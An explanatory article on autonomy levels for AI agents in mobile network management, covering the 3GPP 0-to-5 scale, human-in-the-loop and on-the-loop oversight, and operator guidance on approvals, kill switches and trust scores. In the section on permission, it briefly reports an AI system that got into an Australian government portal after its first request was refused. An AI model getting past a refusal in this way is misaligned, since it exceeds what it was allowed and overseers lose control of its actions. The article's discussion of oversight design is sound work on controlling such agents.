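# Autonomy levels for AI agents, the 3GPP scale from 0 to 5, and human oversight

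## What an autonomy level is

An autonomy level is a rank on a scale of how much of a task a system performs without a person. The lowest level generally means that people do the whole task, and the highest means that they take no part or only watch. Carmakers use such a scale for driving automation, with levels from 0 to 5, and telecom operators use others for mobile network management. More recently, researchers and companies have written scales for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions, usually through software tools.

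When thousands of phones crowd onto a mobile mast beside a Christmas market, calls can start to drop. A software agent that monitors the network finds the fault and works out a repair, such as shifting capacity towards the overloaded antenna. It could then propose the repair to an engineer or make the change itself.

The operator Deutsche Telekom has used an agent for this kind of trouble in Germany since November 2025. The RAN Guardian Agent works on the radio access network, the antennas and base stations that connect phones to the rest of the network. In its first month it triggered more than 100 corrective actions by itself at Christmas markets, according to Geelen (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*. The figure is the company's own and includes actions whether or not they fixed the problem.

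When the agent went live, Geelen described it as a chain of three parts. The first searches online directories and social media for upcoming public events and estimates their size. The second works out whether nearby antennas can carry the expected traffic, monitors the load in real time and recommends measures. The third carries out the measures and documents the outcome. An operator could have an engineer take over after the second part without making the diagnosis worse. In Deutsche Telekom's *MINDR* (2026), a factsheet on a successor system that covers the whole network, the agents "recommend or initiate corrective actions where appropriate", so someone has to decide what is appropriate.

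### Four meanings of "how autonomous"

Someone who asks how autonomous an AI agent is may want to know what it can do, what it actually does, what its operator allows it to do, or how closely anyone watches it.

Capability is what a system is able to do, whether or not it has permission. The RAN Guardian Agent can reallocate network resources and adjust configurations. Geelen reports that during the Carnival season of February 2026, the agent identified around 130 events that were each expected to draw more than 10,000 people. These events relied on 611 mobile sites, only five of which reached peak load, and the agent adjusted those five. It adjusted so few because few sites ran short of capacity, so the number is a poor measure of what the agent could have done under heavier load.

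Permission is what an organisation allows a system to do without asking. Tomás (2026) reports in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* that the company wants increasingly autonomous networks and is extending its agents beyond the radio network, but keeps human approval for critical changes. An agent may be able to make a critical change and still have to ask first. A system can also do more than it is permitted to do. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, mentions an AI system that got into an Australian government portal after its first request was refused. Pearce worries that telecom operators may be unable to prove what an agent did, why it did it, or whether it kept within the limits they had set.

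The fourth meaning is how closely people supervise the agent. Two operators could run identical agents with identical permissions, one with an engineer watching at a console all evening and the other with nobody checking until Monday. A reader cannot tell which arrangement was in place from the count of 100 corrective actions alone.

The four can also change separately. A new model may make an agent more capable while its permissions stay the same, and a change in the shift roster can reduce supervision without changing the agent's capability or permissions. A single number has to represent one of the four or combine several.

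*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates the risk of agents that an organisation builds for itself on twelve separately scored dimensions. Its "autonomy" score covers only supervision. Another score covers what the agent may do, rising from read-only or advisory work to the execution of full transactions, and another covers the range of systems it can reach. An agent that reads one internal database with nobody watching would score high on autonomy and low on the other two.

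They also separate autonomy from agency, the quality that makes something an agent. They assess agency with a borrowed checklist of six properties. A system with a goal, a way to perceive its surroundings and a way to act on them has minimal agency. If it also works in repeated cycles, adjusts to feedback and has a defined stopping point, it counts as fully agentic. None of the six properties requires that people be absent, so a fully agentic system can still wait for approval at every step.

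### In the loop and on the loop

Human oversight is what people do to check, approve, correct or stop a system, before, during or after it acts. Two arrangements are common. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts, so the network stays as it was if the engineer doesn't respond. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so a change goes through unless the engineer stops it.

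The conference paper *Beyond Levels of Automation* lists a third term, "out of the loop", alongside these two as degrees of human involvement and control. Liu and colleagues score autonomy in much the same three steps. Agents that need a person for every action score lowest, agents that a person can interrupt score in the middle, and agents that run with no real-time oversight score highest.

### Automation and autonomy in a mobile network

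Managing a mobile network means setting up services, configuring equipment, checking performance, repairing faults and adjusting the network as demand changes. 3GPP, a partnership of standards bodies, writes the technical specifications for mobile networks. Its levels from 0 to 5 describe how people and the telecom system divide this management work. Operators mostly cite a separate 0-to-5 scale from TM Forum, a telecom industry association.

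Much of the work runs as a closed loop, in which a system repeatedly monitors, analyses, decides and acts. For example, when a mobile service fails, huge numbers of phones keep trying to reconnect. This flood of requests, called a signalling storm, can bring down other equipment. A closed loop can detect the problem, then either limit traffic under rules that engineers wrote in advance or switch the service to a standby path, and then check again.

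Such a loop runs without human intervention, but it is automation rather than autonomy under the distinction in ETSI's *Study of ZSM Framework from Automation to Autonomy* (2026). ETSI is a European standards body for telecoms, and its ZSM (zero-touch network and service management) group works on running networks with little human work. The study gives that group's views and is not binding. It defines automation as making a task executable without human intervention. Autonomy is the ability to achieve goals by one's own means, also without human intervention, while adapting to changes in the network and its surroundings. The main difference is adaptation. An autonomous system can cope with circumstances its designers did not foresee, but ETSI describes it as less predictable than automation, which works within the circumstances they planned for.

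The group's example is a customer who complains that video stutters. In the familiar version, measurements along one path through the network are out of range, and the closed loop detects this and applies an established remedy. In the unfamiliar version, every performance indicator looks normal, so the loop has nothing to react to. A second loop then has to reason about possible causes and change how the first one decides and acts. ETSI's group now links autonomy with generative AI because of this kind of learning and reasoning.

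This distinction does not always match how much people do. A script that restarts a failed server needs no person and exercises no judgement. An agent that works out the cause of an unfamiliar fault does harder thinking, but it cannot act until an engineer approves. A scale that ranked systems only by how little people do would put the script above the agent.

As systems make more of the decisions, how people state what they want matters more. An intent states the result someone wants from a network, without the steps to reach it. "Keep video calls clear around the market until midnight" is an intent, whereas an order to change a setting on a particular antenna is not. ETSI illustrates the difficulty with a cleaning robot. Its user could specify where and how to sweep, which kinds of dirt to remove, or what the floor should look like afterwards, but only the last resembles an intent. A network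 must also serve many intents at once, and some conflict, such as saving electricity and keeping speeds high. ETSI regards these conflicts as an open problem.

It also calls for guardrails, its term for limits on what autonomous agents can do. Its examples are a cost ceiling on each service's scaling operations, real-time monitoring for abnormal decisions, and an emergency stop. The cost ceiling is oversight that people exercise before the agent acts, and the other two apply while it is running.

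### Where ordered scales came from

Operators tend to describe the move towards autonomy as a series of steps. In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Philippe Ensarguet, a software engineering executive at the French operator Orange, describes agents that first assist people, then recommend actions, then act within defined boundaries, and eventually coordinate operations across different parts of the network. The operator has to earn trust at each step. These steps amount to an ordered scale of autonomy, an idea that is nearly fifty years old.

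The idea of an autonomy level comes from work on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, fully autonomous robots did not exist, and many undersea jobs varied too much for fixed automation. The practical answer was to share the work between a person and a computer. In the same laboratory at MIT, an operator could teach a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut, let the computer run the routine, and take back control by pulling on the stick or pressing a stop button.

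Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of sharing decisions between a person and a computer. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers options, first a complete set, then a few, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts by itself. At level 7 it always tells the person what it did, at level 8 it does so if asked, and at level 9 it does so only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

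A person's silence blocks an action at level 5 but allows it at level 6, much as it does with a human in the loop and a human on the loop. Near the top of the scale, a computer at level 9 does no more of the task than one at level 7, but it keeps people less informed. Even the first well-known scale therefore combined two quantities, how much of the task the computer does and how much it tells people.

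In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what people do better than machines, such as improvising and exercising judgement, and what machines do better, such as responding quickly. The popular view in the 1970s was that a system was either automated or not. Sheridan and Verplank meant their levels to counter that view, according to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. Critics later complained that the levels gave designers no guidance on how to use them, but the 1978 report was never meant to give any. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

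That same year he and two colleagues revised the idea in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divided a task into four stages of information processing: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Each stage has its own level. The agent at the Christmas market might gather and analyse its data with no help, propose one fix, and leave the change itself to an engineer. Its level would be high for the first two stages, medium for the third and low for the fourth. Averaging these levels would hide the most useful fact about the agent, which is the stage at which a person gets involved. 3GPP likewise considers several kinds of task separately in its scale.

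Parasuraman and colleagues also gave the revised model a different purpose, offering it as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They argued that the choice matters because automation changes what people do rather than just taking work away from them.

### Describing a system or deciding its oversight

Both purposes still appear in current practice. Liu and colleagues assign any agent at the top level of a five-level autonomy scale to their highest risk tier, whatever its other scores. That tier carries controls such as third-party validation, so the level helps determine the oversight. Under Deutsche Telekom's rule that a person must approve critical changes, oversight depends instead on the change, since an agent at any level could propose a critical one.

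People who agree on what an autonomy level measures can still disagree about whether it should determine how much human oversight an agent gets. Some want each step up the scale to bring prescribed safeguards. Others would use the level only as a description, and set oversight by how much harm the agent could do and how well it has performed so far.

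## How 3GPP defines network autonomy from level 0 to level 5

3GPP designed its scale as a route for operators to follow, from level 0, where people manage the network by hand, to level 5, where the network manages itself. Each step is called an autonomous network level. The definitions are in TS 28.100, which ETSI also publishes under its own number as *5G; Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2024). The specification defines an autonomous network as a telecom system (the network and the software that manages it) that can govern itself "with minimal to no human intervention".

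A 5G network carries so many devices and such different services that it has become complex to manage, and 3GPP expects autonomy to lower running costs and improve service. It regards full autonomy as a long-term goal even for a single kind of work, such as handling faults. In *Autonomous Network Standardization in WG SA5*, Tovinger and Zou recommend that operators split a workflow into small tasks, automate the simpler ones first and gradually move on to harder ones. The two were chair and vice-chair of SA5, the 3GPP working group responsible for network management.

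### From a study to a specification

3GPP automated parts of network management long before it defined levels of autonomy. From 2008, it standardised self-organising functions for 4G networks, including functions that configure new equipment and recover from faults (Tovinger and Zou, 2020, *3GPP SA5 introduction on Autonomous Networks*). SA5 later studied how to define levels of autonomy and put the results in a technical report, TR 28.810. 3GPP still uses the table from that study, with every cell unchanged, but some of the vocabulary is different. For example, what the study called "rules" and "policies" is now called "control information".

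A 3GPP technical report cannot impose requirements, so SA5 also started work on a specification. The specification's page on the 3GPP portal, *Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2020), gives July 2020 as its creation date and lists Xi Cao of China Mobile as the rapporteur in charge of it. In March 2021, 3GPP (2021) told TM Forum about the draft in a liaison statement, a formal letter between standards bodies, and copied in the Internet Engineering Task Force. 3GPP asked for feedback on the concepts, the dimensions for evaluating a level and the table, and for news of TM Forum's own work on levels.

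In August 2021, the equipment maker Ericsson, a large member, submitted *Way forward for ANL WI* to an SA5 meeting. Ericsson criticised the draft for specifying many requirements without any technical solutions, and wanted SA5 to remove every requirement that had no solution before making the specification public.

TS 28.100 came under formal change control in December 2021 as part of 3GPP's Release 17, and ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2022) followed in May 2022. The change history lists only one correction since, to the technical solutions for fault management. The Release 18 version of April 2024 was an automatic upgrade.

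As of April 2025, the portal listed no newer edition of TS 28.100. ETSI's *5G; Study on evaluation of autonomous network levels* (2025), a companion study on how to rate levels, moved to Release 19 in September 2025, so a Release 19 edition of TS 28.100 may have followed. In either case, the definitions date largely from 2021, several years before Deutsche Telekom began using its first agent on the radio network.

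### Five categories of management work

To describe who does what, 3GPP sorts management work into five task categories, including awareness, analysis, decision and execution. Awareness means collecting, cleaning and filtering measurements, alarms and settings from the network. Analysis means finding problems, predicting further ones, tracing their causes and recommending remedies. Decision means evaluating those remedies and choosing what to do, and execution means doing it.

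The remaining category, intent handling, comes before and after the other four. It translates an intent, such as a limit on how much of the district may have weak coverage, into detailed operations or rules for the other tasks. Afterwards, it checks whether the network has met the intent.

Apart from intent handling, these categories closely resemble the four stages described by Parasuraman and colleagues, who gave each stage its own level. 3GPP instead defined six levels, each a fixed combination across all the categories. In the table below, "people" includes people who use software tools. "System" means the telecom system does all the work in a category, and "shared" means people and the system do it together.

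| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Manual operating network | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1: Assisted operating network | Shared | Shared | People | People | People |
| 2: Preliminary autonomous network | System | Shared | Shared | People | People |
| 3: Intermediate autonomous network | System | System | Shared | Shared | People |
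| 4: Advanced autonomous network | System | System | System | System | Shared |
| 5: Full autonomous network | System | System | System | System | System |

The columns list the categories in the order the system takes them over, which differs from the order of the work. Execution is the last step in practice but the first that people hand over completely. People make every decision through level 2, and the system first takes part in deciding at level 3.

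The steps also differ in size. From level 3 to level 4, three cells of the table change, because the system takes over analysis and decision completely and begins to share intent handling. Only one cell changes from level 4 to level 5.

### Control information

When the system shares a task with people, it uses control information, 3GPP's term for rules or policies that help the system perform the task or guide how it does so. Examples include the signal strength below which coverage counts as weak, a filter for redundant alarms, and a template for configuring a new base station.

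At higher levels, the system writes more of this information itself. Up to level 3, people write the rules for each task they share with the system. At level 4, they can state an intent and let the system work out those rules, but they still write a second set of rules for how the system translates intents and judges whether the network has met them. At level 5, the system generates the second set as well.

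A level 5 network could still get its goals from people, even though every cell in its row reads "system". In ETSI's text, intent handling begins with an intent from an operator or a customer, and stating that intent is not one of the listed tasks.

People use control information to oversee a network in advance, much as they would use a cost ceiling. For example, an engineer who limits how far an antenna may tilt restricts all later adjustments without approving any of them individually. In this way, people have considerable influence over a level 3 network, though they may never see a particular change before it happens.

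### One level for each scenario and scope

An autonomy level applies to one kind of work in one part of the network. 3GPP calls the kind of work a scenario and distinguishes four types: planning, deployment, maintenance and optimisation. TS 28.100 does not cover planning. 3GPP calls the part of the network the management scope, which may be a single piece of equipment, one domain such as the radio network, or several domains. 3GPP also lists a fourth scope, the communication service that customers receive, but has not specified it.

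Both dimensions affect how hard autonomy is to achieve. For example, working across domains is harder than working within one because the system must also coordinate between them. A network can therefore have many levels at once. ETSI's *5G; Study on enhancement of autonomous network levels* (2024) describes an operator that wants level 3 for radio coverage but only level 2 for throughput, the speed at which phones send and receive data. The study on rating levels allows finer divisions by radio technology, aspect of performance and surroundings, so coverage along a high-speed railway could have a different level from coverage indoors.

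3GPP describes a network's overall level as "a comprehensive reflection" of the individual levels but gives no formula for combining them. Only level 5 is clear, since it requires the whole network to be fully autonomous in every scenario and scope.

In 2021, Ericsson argued that the draft's opening clauses described levels for a network, but its detailed clauses classified individual functions. Ericsson proposed that the scope statement refer to levels of autonomous functions in a 3GPP network, and the published specification uses that phrase. An operator that announces "level 4" without naming the function therefore leaves out part of the definition.

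### Network optimisation from task A to task J

3GPP works out the optimisation scenario most fully. Optimisation means monitoring the network's performance and adjusting the network to improve it. ETSI's text divides this work into ten tasks, lettered A to J, and at every level assigns each task to people, the system or both.

| Task | Category | Shared from level | System alone from level |
|---|---|---|---|
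| A: Turn the intent into control information | Intent handling | 4 | 5 |
| B: Check whether the network has met the intent | Intent handling | 4 | 5 |
| C: Collect data about the network | Awareness | 1 | 3 |
| D: Identify problems | Analysis | 2 | 3 |
| E: Predict where performance will deteriorate | Analysis | 3 | 4 |
| F: Sort a problem into a type | Analysis | 2 | 3 |
| G: Find its root cause | Analysis | 2 | 4 |
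| H: Recommend adjustments | Analysis | 3 | 4 |
| I: Evaluate the recommendations and choose | Decision | 3 | 4 |
| J: Make the adjustment | Execution | 1 | 2 |

At level 0, engineers do all ten tasks for the district with the poor signal. They gather the measurements, work out what is wrong, choose a new antenna setting and enter it.

At level 1, people do all the thinking. The system makes the adjustment (J) once people have specified the new values, and collects some of the data (C), following instructions on what to collect.

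At level 2 the system collects all the relevant data, including information about the surroundings such as an electronic map. Using rules that people have written, it then identifies the problem (D), sorts it into a type such as weak coverage or high load (F), and looks for the root cause (G). The system also now handles all of the execution. Engineers still predict future problems (E), work out a remedy (H) and decide whether to apply it (I).

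The level 2 clause labels execution as task I instead of J, and a few lines later it also assigns task I to people. The task definitions resolve the contradiction, since J is execution and I is the choice of remedy.

At level 3, the system also predicts deterioration, recommends adjustments and chooses between them, all based on control information from people. It collects data and identifies and sorts problems on its own, but still shares root cause analysis with people. Their remaining tasks are to translate intents into control information and check the results (A and B).

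3GPP also introduces the term "closed loop automation" at level 3. Under the definition in Tovinger and Zou's slides, people may configure such a loop at the start but do not intervene inside it. At level 2, a person still has to choose the remedy, so the system only helps people complete the loop. From level 3, the system can complete the loop by itself, so a bad rule can lead directly to a bad adjustment.

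At level 4, an operator can give the system a coverage target instead of a set of rules. The system derives the rules (A), carries out tasks C to J alone, and reports whether it has met the target (B). People supply only the control information for translating and evaluating intents.

Level 5 removes that part and also requires the system to run the entire optimisation workflow for all scenarios. A system that can manage coverage without human help in cities but not in the countryside would presumably not reach level 5.

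The main table lists analysis as shared at both level 2 and level 3, but the breakdown into ten tasks shows that the division of work differs. At level 2, the system helps with three of the five analysis tasks and people do the other two. At level 3, the system does two alone and shares the remaining three with people, a difference an operator would notice in its staffing.

### Fault management and new base stations

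3GPP describes two other kinds of work in the same way. One is the deployment of radio equipment such as base stations, which it divides into eight tasks. At level 1, the system downloads and activates software and settings that people have prepared. At level 2, it can prepare the settings from a template. At level 3, it chooses the settings and runs the tests, including a trial call to check that two subscribers can reach each other.

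The other is fault management, which has eleven tasks. One is again finding the root cause, but here people do it alone until level 3, whereas in optimisation a level 2 system shares the task with them. Both arrangements agree with the main table, which requires only that the system do some of the analysis at level 2. Two level 2 systems can therefore differ in whether they help look for the cause.

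When a broken part has no backup and no automatic remedy works, someone has to make a physical repair, such as replacing a battery or fixing a cable. 3GPP considers such repairs beyond the telecom system and excludes them from its classification of fault management. A network could therefore reach level 5 for fault management and still need technicians for these repairs.

### Rating a coverage system

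ETSI's version of the companion study describes three steps for turning the definitions into a rating. The evaluator first chooses what to rate, including the scenario and the management scope, then maps the actual workflow onto 3GPP's standard tasks, and finally compares what the system does in each task with the definition of each level.

The study's example is a system that optimises radio coverage. It uses measurements of signal strength and quality, and its adjustments include changing the tilt, direction or shape of an antenna's beam. The system collects coverage data (C), identifies problems (D), sorts them (F) and analyses their causes (G), using control information from people for each task. It makes the adjustments (J) entirely by itself, and people do the other five tasks.

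This is level 2. The system is above level 1 because it takes part in analysis and handles execution alone. It is below level 3 because people still make the predictions, work out the adjustments and choose between them (tasks E, H and I). People also still share tasks C, D and F with the system, which would perform them alone at level 3.

This comparison is easy because the example matches the definition of level 2 task by task. The comparison also leaves out how well the system works. Another example in the study is a hypothetical system that can trace the cause of coverage problems in 10% of the affected cells, the areas that antennas serve. New autonomy functions raise this to 90%. Root cause analysis could count as shared between the engineers and the system in both cases, so the level might not change even though the engineers would have far less to do.

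3GPP considered separate indicators for such gains, including the reduction in cells with weak coverage, the share of tasks the system completes automatically and the time saved on a round of optimisation. In a hypothetical example for faults, average recovery time falls from three hours to 30 minutes. 3GPP recommended no binding work on any of these indicators and left numerical scores for systems within the same level to individual evaluators.

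### Six levels out of 243 possible profiles

A real system doesn't have to match a row of the table. Each of the five categories has three possible values, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 possible profiles. This total is calculated here from 3GPP's table and isn't a figure 3GPP gives. The six levels account for six of these profiles, or about 2.5%.

Most of the other 237 are of little practical interest. For example, few operators would want a system that chooses remedies alone but relies on people to collect every measurement. A fairer count would include only profiles in which the system never has a larger part in a later column of the table than in an earlier one. There are 21 such profiles, again by calculation, and 15 of them have no level.

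One of those 15 is a natural way to use an AI agent. The agent collects the data, diagnoses the problem and recommends a remedy without help. An engineer then decides, and the agent carries out the decision. From left to right, its profile is system, system, system, people, people. The agent exceeds level 2 in awareness and analysis but does not reach level 3, which requires the system to share in decisions.

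An evaluator could award the highest level at which the agent meets or exceeds every cell, which would be level 2. Another evaluator might argue that approving a machine's proposal is a shared decision, which would put the same agent at level 3. 3GPP's description of level 3 counts against this argument, because at that level the system performs some decision tasks automatically under rules set by people. But 3GPP's definition of "shared" is broad enough to include approval. Neither the specification nor the study on rating gives a rule for mixed profiles.

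### What the specification contains on oversight

TS 28.100 has very little on human oversight. Its most general provision, a note under the main table, gives a "human reviewed decision" the highest authority when it conflicts with a decision generated by the system. This applies at every level, so an engineer can overrule even a level 5 system.

However, the note matters only if someone reviews the decision, and 3GPP does not require a review at any level or require the system to wait for one. If the system has already changed the antenna by the time an engineer looks, the engineer can only change it back.

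In fault management at level 5, a person "can optionally supervise" the actions that the system generates. Under 3GPP's drafting rules, "can" marks a possibility, while "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. The sentence therefore establishes only that supervision is possible. The level 5 definitions for optimisation and for deploying radio equipment contain no equivalent provision.

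3GPP's framework does not address how people and the system work together at the middle levels, which 3GPP says depends on the scenario. Its table could describe as a shared decision both level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the system needs a person's approval to act, and level 6, where a person can veto the action. A level 3 rating could therefore mean that an engineer is in the loop, on the loop or involved only as the author of the rules.

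The specification is more concrete about interfaces. It requires the management system to let an authorised user (which may be a person's software tool) enter control information and get certain results. In fault management at level 3, that user must be able to see the root cause, the recommended recovery and any predicted fault, which an engineer can then review.

The equivalent list for optimisation is shorter. At level 3 it adds two requirements, one for entering rules about analysis and one for rules about decisions. TS 28.100 does not require suppliers to provide a way to read the recommended adjustment, though an operator may well have a tool that displays it.

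### The missing requirements at level 4

The Release 18 text states that it does not specify additional management-service requirements for level 4 in optimisation, deployment or fault management. It describes what a level 4 system can do but adds no requirements for what people must be able to ask of it or learn from it. The requirements for levels 1 to 3 still apply, since each level's list adds to the previous one.

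3GPP knew of the gap, and its study on enhancing the levels, approved in December 2023, proposed two requirements for each kind of work. In ETSI's edition, these would let an authorised user specify an intent and find out whether the system had fulfilled it. The automatic upgrade to Release 18 four months later did not include these requirements. The documents give no reason, although Ericsson had earlier asked SA5 to remove requirements without solutions.

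Both proposals would help an operator that sets goals and checks outcomes, but they would not let the operator inspect a particular decision before the system acts or halt an adjustment in progress. So at the level where people no longer take part in deciding, even the complete set would support oversight mainly before and after the action.

### What a level assigns

An autonomous network level specifies which tasks people do, which the system does and which they share in a given scenario and scope. It does not specify who should review a decision, how quickly that person must respond or which changes need approval. TS 28.100 also has no category for the damage a wrong change could cause, so two systems that manage the same kind of equipment in the same way have the same level, even if one serves a village and the other a hospital.

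3GPP defines a level as a set of autonomy capabilities, rather than permissions, but its table identifies each level by how much people take part. This makes it hard to avoid conflicting ratings of the same network. An evaluator who looks at what the software supports could choose level 4, while one who watches engineers approve each change would choose a lower one.

3GPP has considered letting operators request an autonomy level. In the enhancement study, an operator requests level 3 for coverage optimisation, and the management system selects the functions that can provide it. The system identifies these functions to the operator and explains how to monitor and control them, and the operator then assesses them and decides whether to switch them on. The level would then be a setting as well as a description, though still without fixed rules on supervision. The study recommended no binding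 work on the idea because it depends on how each system implements it.

3GPP has since begun considering AI agents in its preparations for 6G, but so far has not given them their own levels. At an SA5 meeting in Goa in February 2026, members discussed a draft definition from Huawei, CMCC and Ericsson. *Rel-20 pCR TR 32.801-01 Terminology on autonomous agent for management* (2026) describes a management agent as an entity that operates autonomously to achieve a specific goal in managing services and networks. The draft quotes TS 28.100's definition of an autonomous network but does not place agents on the scale.

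*pCR on TR 32.801-01 Consolidated-Category 2* (2026), a second draft for the same meeting from China Mobile, ZTE Corporation, Samsung and China Unicom, proposes five requirements. The 6G management system should support autonomous agents, and the agents should be able to take on goals, perceive, reason and plan, act, and learn. They should solve complex problems across domains and call on existing management functions together. Users should also be able to tell the agents what they require. None of the five requirements covers approving an agent's actions, supervising it or stopping it.

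## How telecom operators decide the oversight of AI agents

Telecom operators mostly use autonomy levels to set targets and report progress. Their guidance on supervising agents relies instead on how much damage an action could do and how well the agent has performed so far. The fullest version of that guidance is *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (August 2026), from the Next Generation Mobile Networks Alliance (NGMN). NGMN represents mobile operators and does not write standards, so its advice is not binding. The report covers how operators should govern agents, and there is much less evidence of what they already do.

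### The levels operators report

NGMN uses TM Forum's scale from 0 to 5 and places most operators at level 2 or 3. It describes level 4 as the next milestone, which operators hope to reach over the next few years in the work where they expect the best returns. Under NGMN's definitions, a level 3 network runs on rules with some help from AI and still needs "significant human oversight" for decisions and coordination between parts of the network. At level 4, AI agents run most processes within limits that people set, and people mainly handle exceptions and governance.

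TM Forum's own figures in its March 2026 report come from a survey of 125 people at 80 companies, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. Of the respondents, 21% said their company operated at level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. Some respondents work for the same company, so these percentages are not shares of companies. In a sample this size, two percentage points is two or three people. An earlier TM Forum survey covered 111 people at 82 companies.

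These answers suggest that "level 2 or 3" mostly means level 2. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile industry association GSMA, likewise found that more than two thirds of operators had not progressed beyond level 2. Most operators expect to reach level 4 around 2030, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence*. Accenture put 79% of operators at level 0 or 1, which contradicts TM Forum's view that most are between levels 2 and 3.

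Operators that claim level 4 usually claim it for one part of the network. In *Assessing CSPs progress towards Level 4 autonomous networks*, TM Forum says operators increasingly declare and validate level 4 in specific domains. Bain's *Accelerating Autonomous Networks* reports that 20% of surveyed operators claim level 4 or 5 in select domains, and that 30 operators have been assessing themselves with TM Forum's evaluation tool. TM Forum considers the tool too subjective and is working to improve it.

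None of these figures shows how closely people supervise the systems or which changes an engineer must approve.

### Approval depends on the action

Having a person approve every action is impractical in a national network. During a winter storm in January 2026, T-Mobile's autonomous network in the United States made around 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep customers connected, Fierce Network reported, citing the company's chief technology officer. An engineer spending one minute on each approval would have needed 500 hours. Some control loops in the radio network repeat every 10 milliseconds to one second, which leaves no time for a person to respond.

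NGMN would therefore reserve people's attention for high-risk steps. In its example of level 4 fault management, a customer complains and a coordinating agent assigns the investigation to an agent for the radio network, which identifies a likely cause with limited confidence. The coordinating agent then brings in an agent for the core network, the central part that routes calls and data. If the two agents propose different causes and conflicting repairs, the coordinating agent resolves the conflict. Human oversight of the repair depends on a risk assessment. The agents make routine changes automatically, and a person is in the loop or on the loop for high-risk steps.

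Human approval therefore continues at level 4, and oversight varies from step to step within a single process. Deutsche Telekom's rule about critical changes works the same way. NGMN lets each operator define "high-risk" and set its own risk tolerance and approval rules. But it wants a person or system to validate and authorise any action that could affect service continuity, network stability or security before the action is taken. It also wants the action to be recorded and, where necessary, reversible.

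Much of the validation would take place on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network where an agent can test a change before making it on the live network. NGMN also wants automatic checks before and after the software that applies the operator's policies. The first check screens incoming requests for safety and validity. The second screens the resulting commands just before they reach the live network, because a language model sometimes invents commands. An agent's access rights should be narrow and expire soon after the task.

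In *6G*, Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026) at the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile propose a more detailed version, which would assign every action to a risk tier. High-impact changes would be tested in a digital twin if it can simulate the task. Routine changes would go through a quicker predictive model, which would estimate the effect on all the equipment they could reach and indicate whether the situation resembles its training data. The system would block a change if a result fell outside the declared limits or if it could not determine whether it did. Nobody has yet tested the complete platform, and Soldani and colleagues point out that a digital twin is only useful as a check if someone has measured how well it predicts.

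For actions already under way, NGMN calls for continuous monitoring, automatic reversal of harmful changes, and a kill switch. People can trigger the switch, or it can trip automatically when the network's performance or the agent's behaviour crosses a threshold. Stopping an agent abruptly could also do harm. For instance, an agent stopped halfway through retuning a group of neighbouring antennas might leave a gap in coverage. NGMN therefore requires an orderly shutdown that protects the live network and saves the logs.

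### A level 4 system that starts at level 3

NGMN also recommends phasing in autonomy. An operator can start by having people supervise a system that is capable of level 4, an arrangement NGMN describes as "effectively L3". Or the operator can start in canary mode, which usually means a trial on a small part of the network. It then gives the system more autonomy as trust grows.

Suppose an agent can detect an overloaded antenna, choose a remedy and apply it. In its first month, engineers approve every remedy. Six months later, they approve only those that affect a hospital or an emergency service. The operator would then report a higher autonomy level, even if the software had not changed, because the oversight the operator chooses determines the agent's working level.

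This makes it hard to use the level to choose the oversight. A rule that level 4 agents may act without approval would be circular, because an agent works at level 4 only once it has that permission. The rule would make sense if the level described capability alone, as 3GPP's definition suggests. But the level would then only identify agents that might need less supervision, and the operator would still need a reason to trust a particular agent.

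NGMN's approach would give AI agents wider access as their trust scores rise. Each agent's score would rise or fall with its performance, measured for example by the accuracy of its decisions, the success rate of its changes and its rate of false alarms. A separate reputation system would log what the agent committed to do and whether it did it. Older results could count for less. Each agent would need a stable identity so that its history stays linked to it.

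The industry has not settled how to measure whether an agent can work with less supervision. NGMN mentions a debate about certifying agents with a kind of driving licence, and it warns that an agent that keeps learning may later fail a certification it once passed. If engineers reject an agent's bad proposals during the supervised phase, the remaining changes will have a high success rate even if the agent's judgement is poor, so the operator would have to count the rejected proposals as well.

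The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is also unclear. NGMN keeps human approval for high-risk steps at level 4 but gives no figure for how much approval that level allows.

Rakuten uses a system rated level 4 to save energy in its live radio network. TM Forum recorded a score of 4.0 for it in February 2026, Soldani and colleagues report. The system collects data every 15 minutes, forecasts conditions and chooses from a narrow set of actions for each cell. It can cut a 4G cell's transmitting antenna paths from four to two, and it can take a 5G cell out of service or bring it back. If performance suffers, it reverses the change. After repeated failures, it opens a ticket for engineers and stops acting on the affected equipment.

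Rakuten doesn't need to approve each change, partly because the system can do little and can undo its changes. The rating covers only some forms of energy saving, and TM Forum validated the assessment method and the evidence rather than the network's actual performance.

Rakuten also required human approval in a study of 68 software services, where a language model helped recommend how much computing capacity each service needed. The average potential cost reduction was 65.4%. Soldani and colleagues point out that this system has no independently assigned autonomy level, so Rakuten evidently did not need one to decide that people should approve the recommendations.

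### Copilots, supervised agents and fully autonomous agents

ETSI's group on zero-touch management has a classification that refers to oversight directly. In ETSI's *Study on the Utilization of Agents in Autonomous Networks* (2026), published in January, one way of classifying agents is by who makes the decisions:

- A copilot gives a human operator information and advice and can help carry out decisions, but the person remains in control.
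- A supervised autonomous agent makes its own decisions, with checkpoints for verifying, adjusting or approving them before critical actions.
- A fully autonomous agent monitors the network, decides and acts without human intervention.

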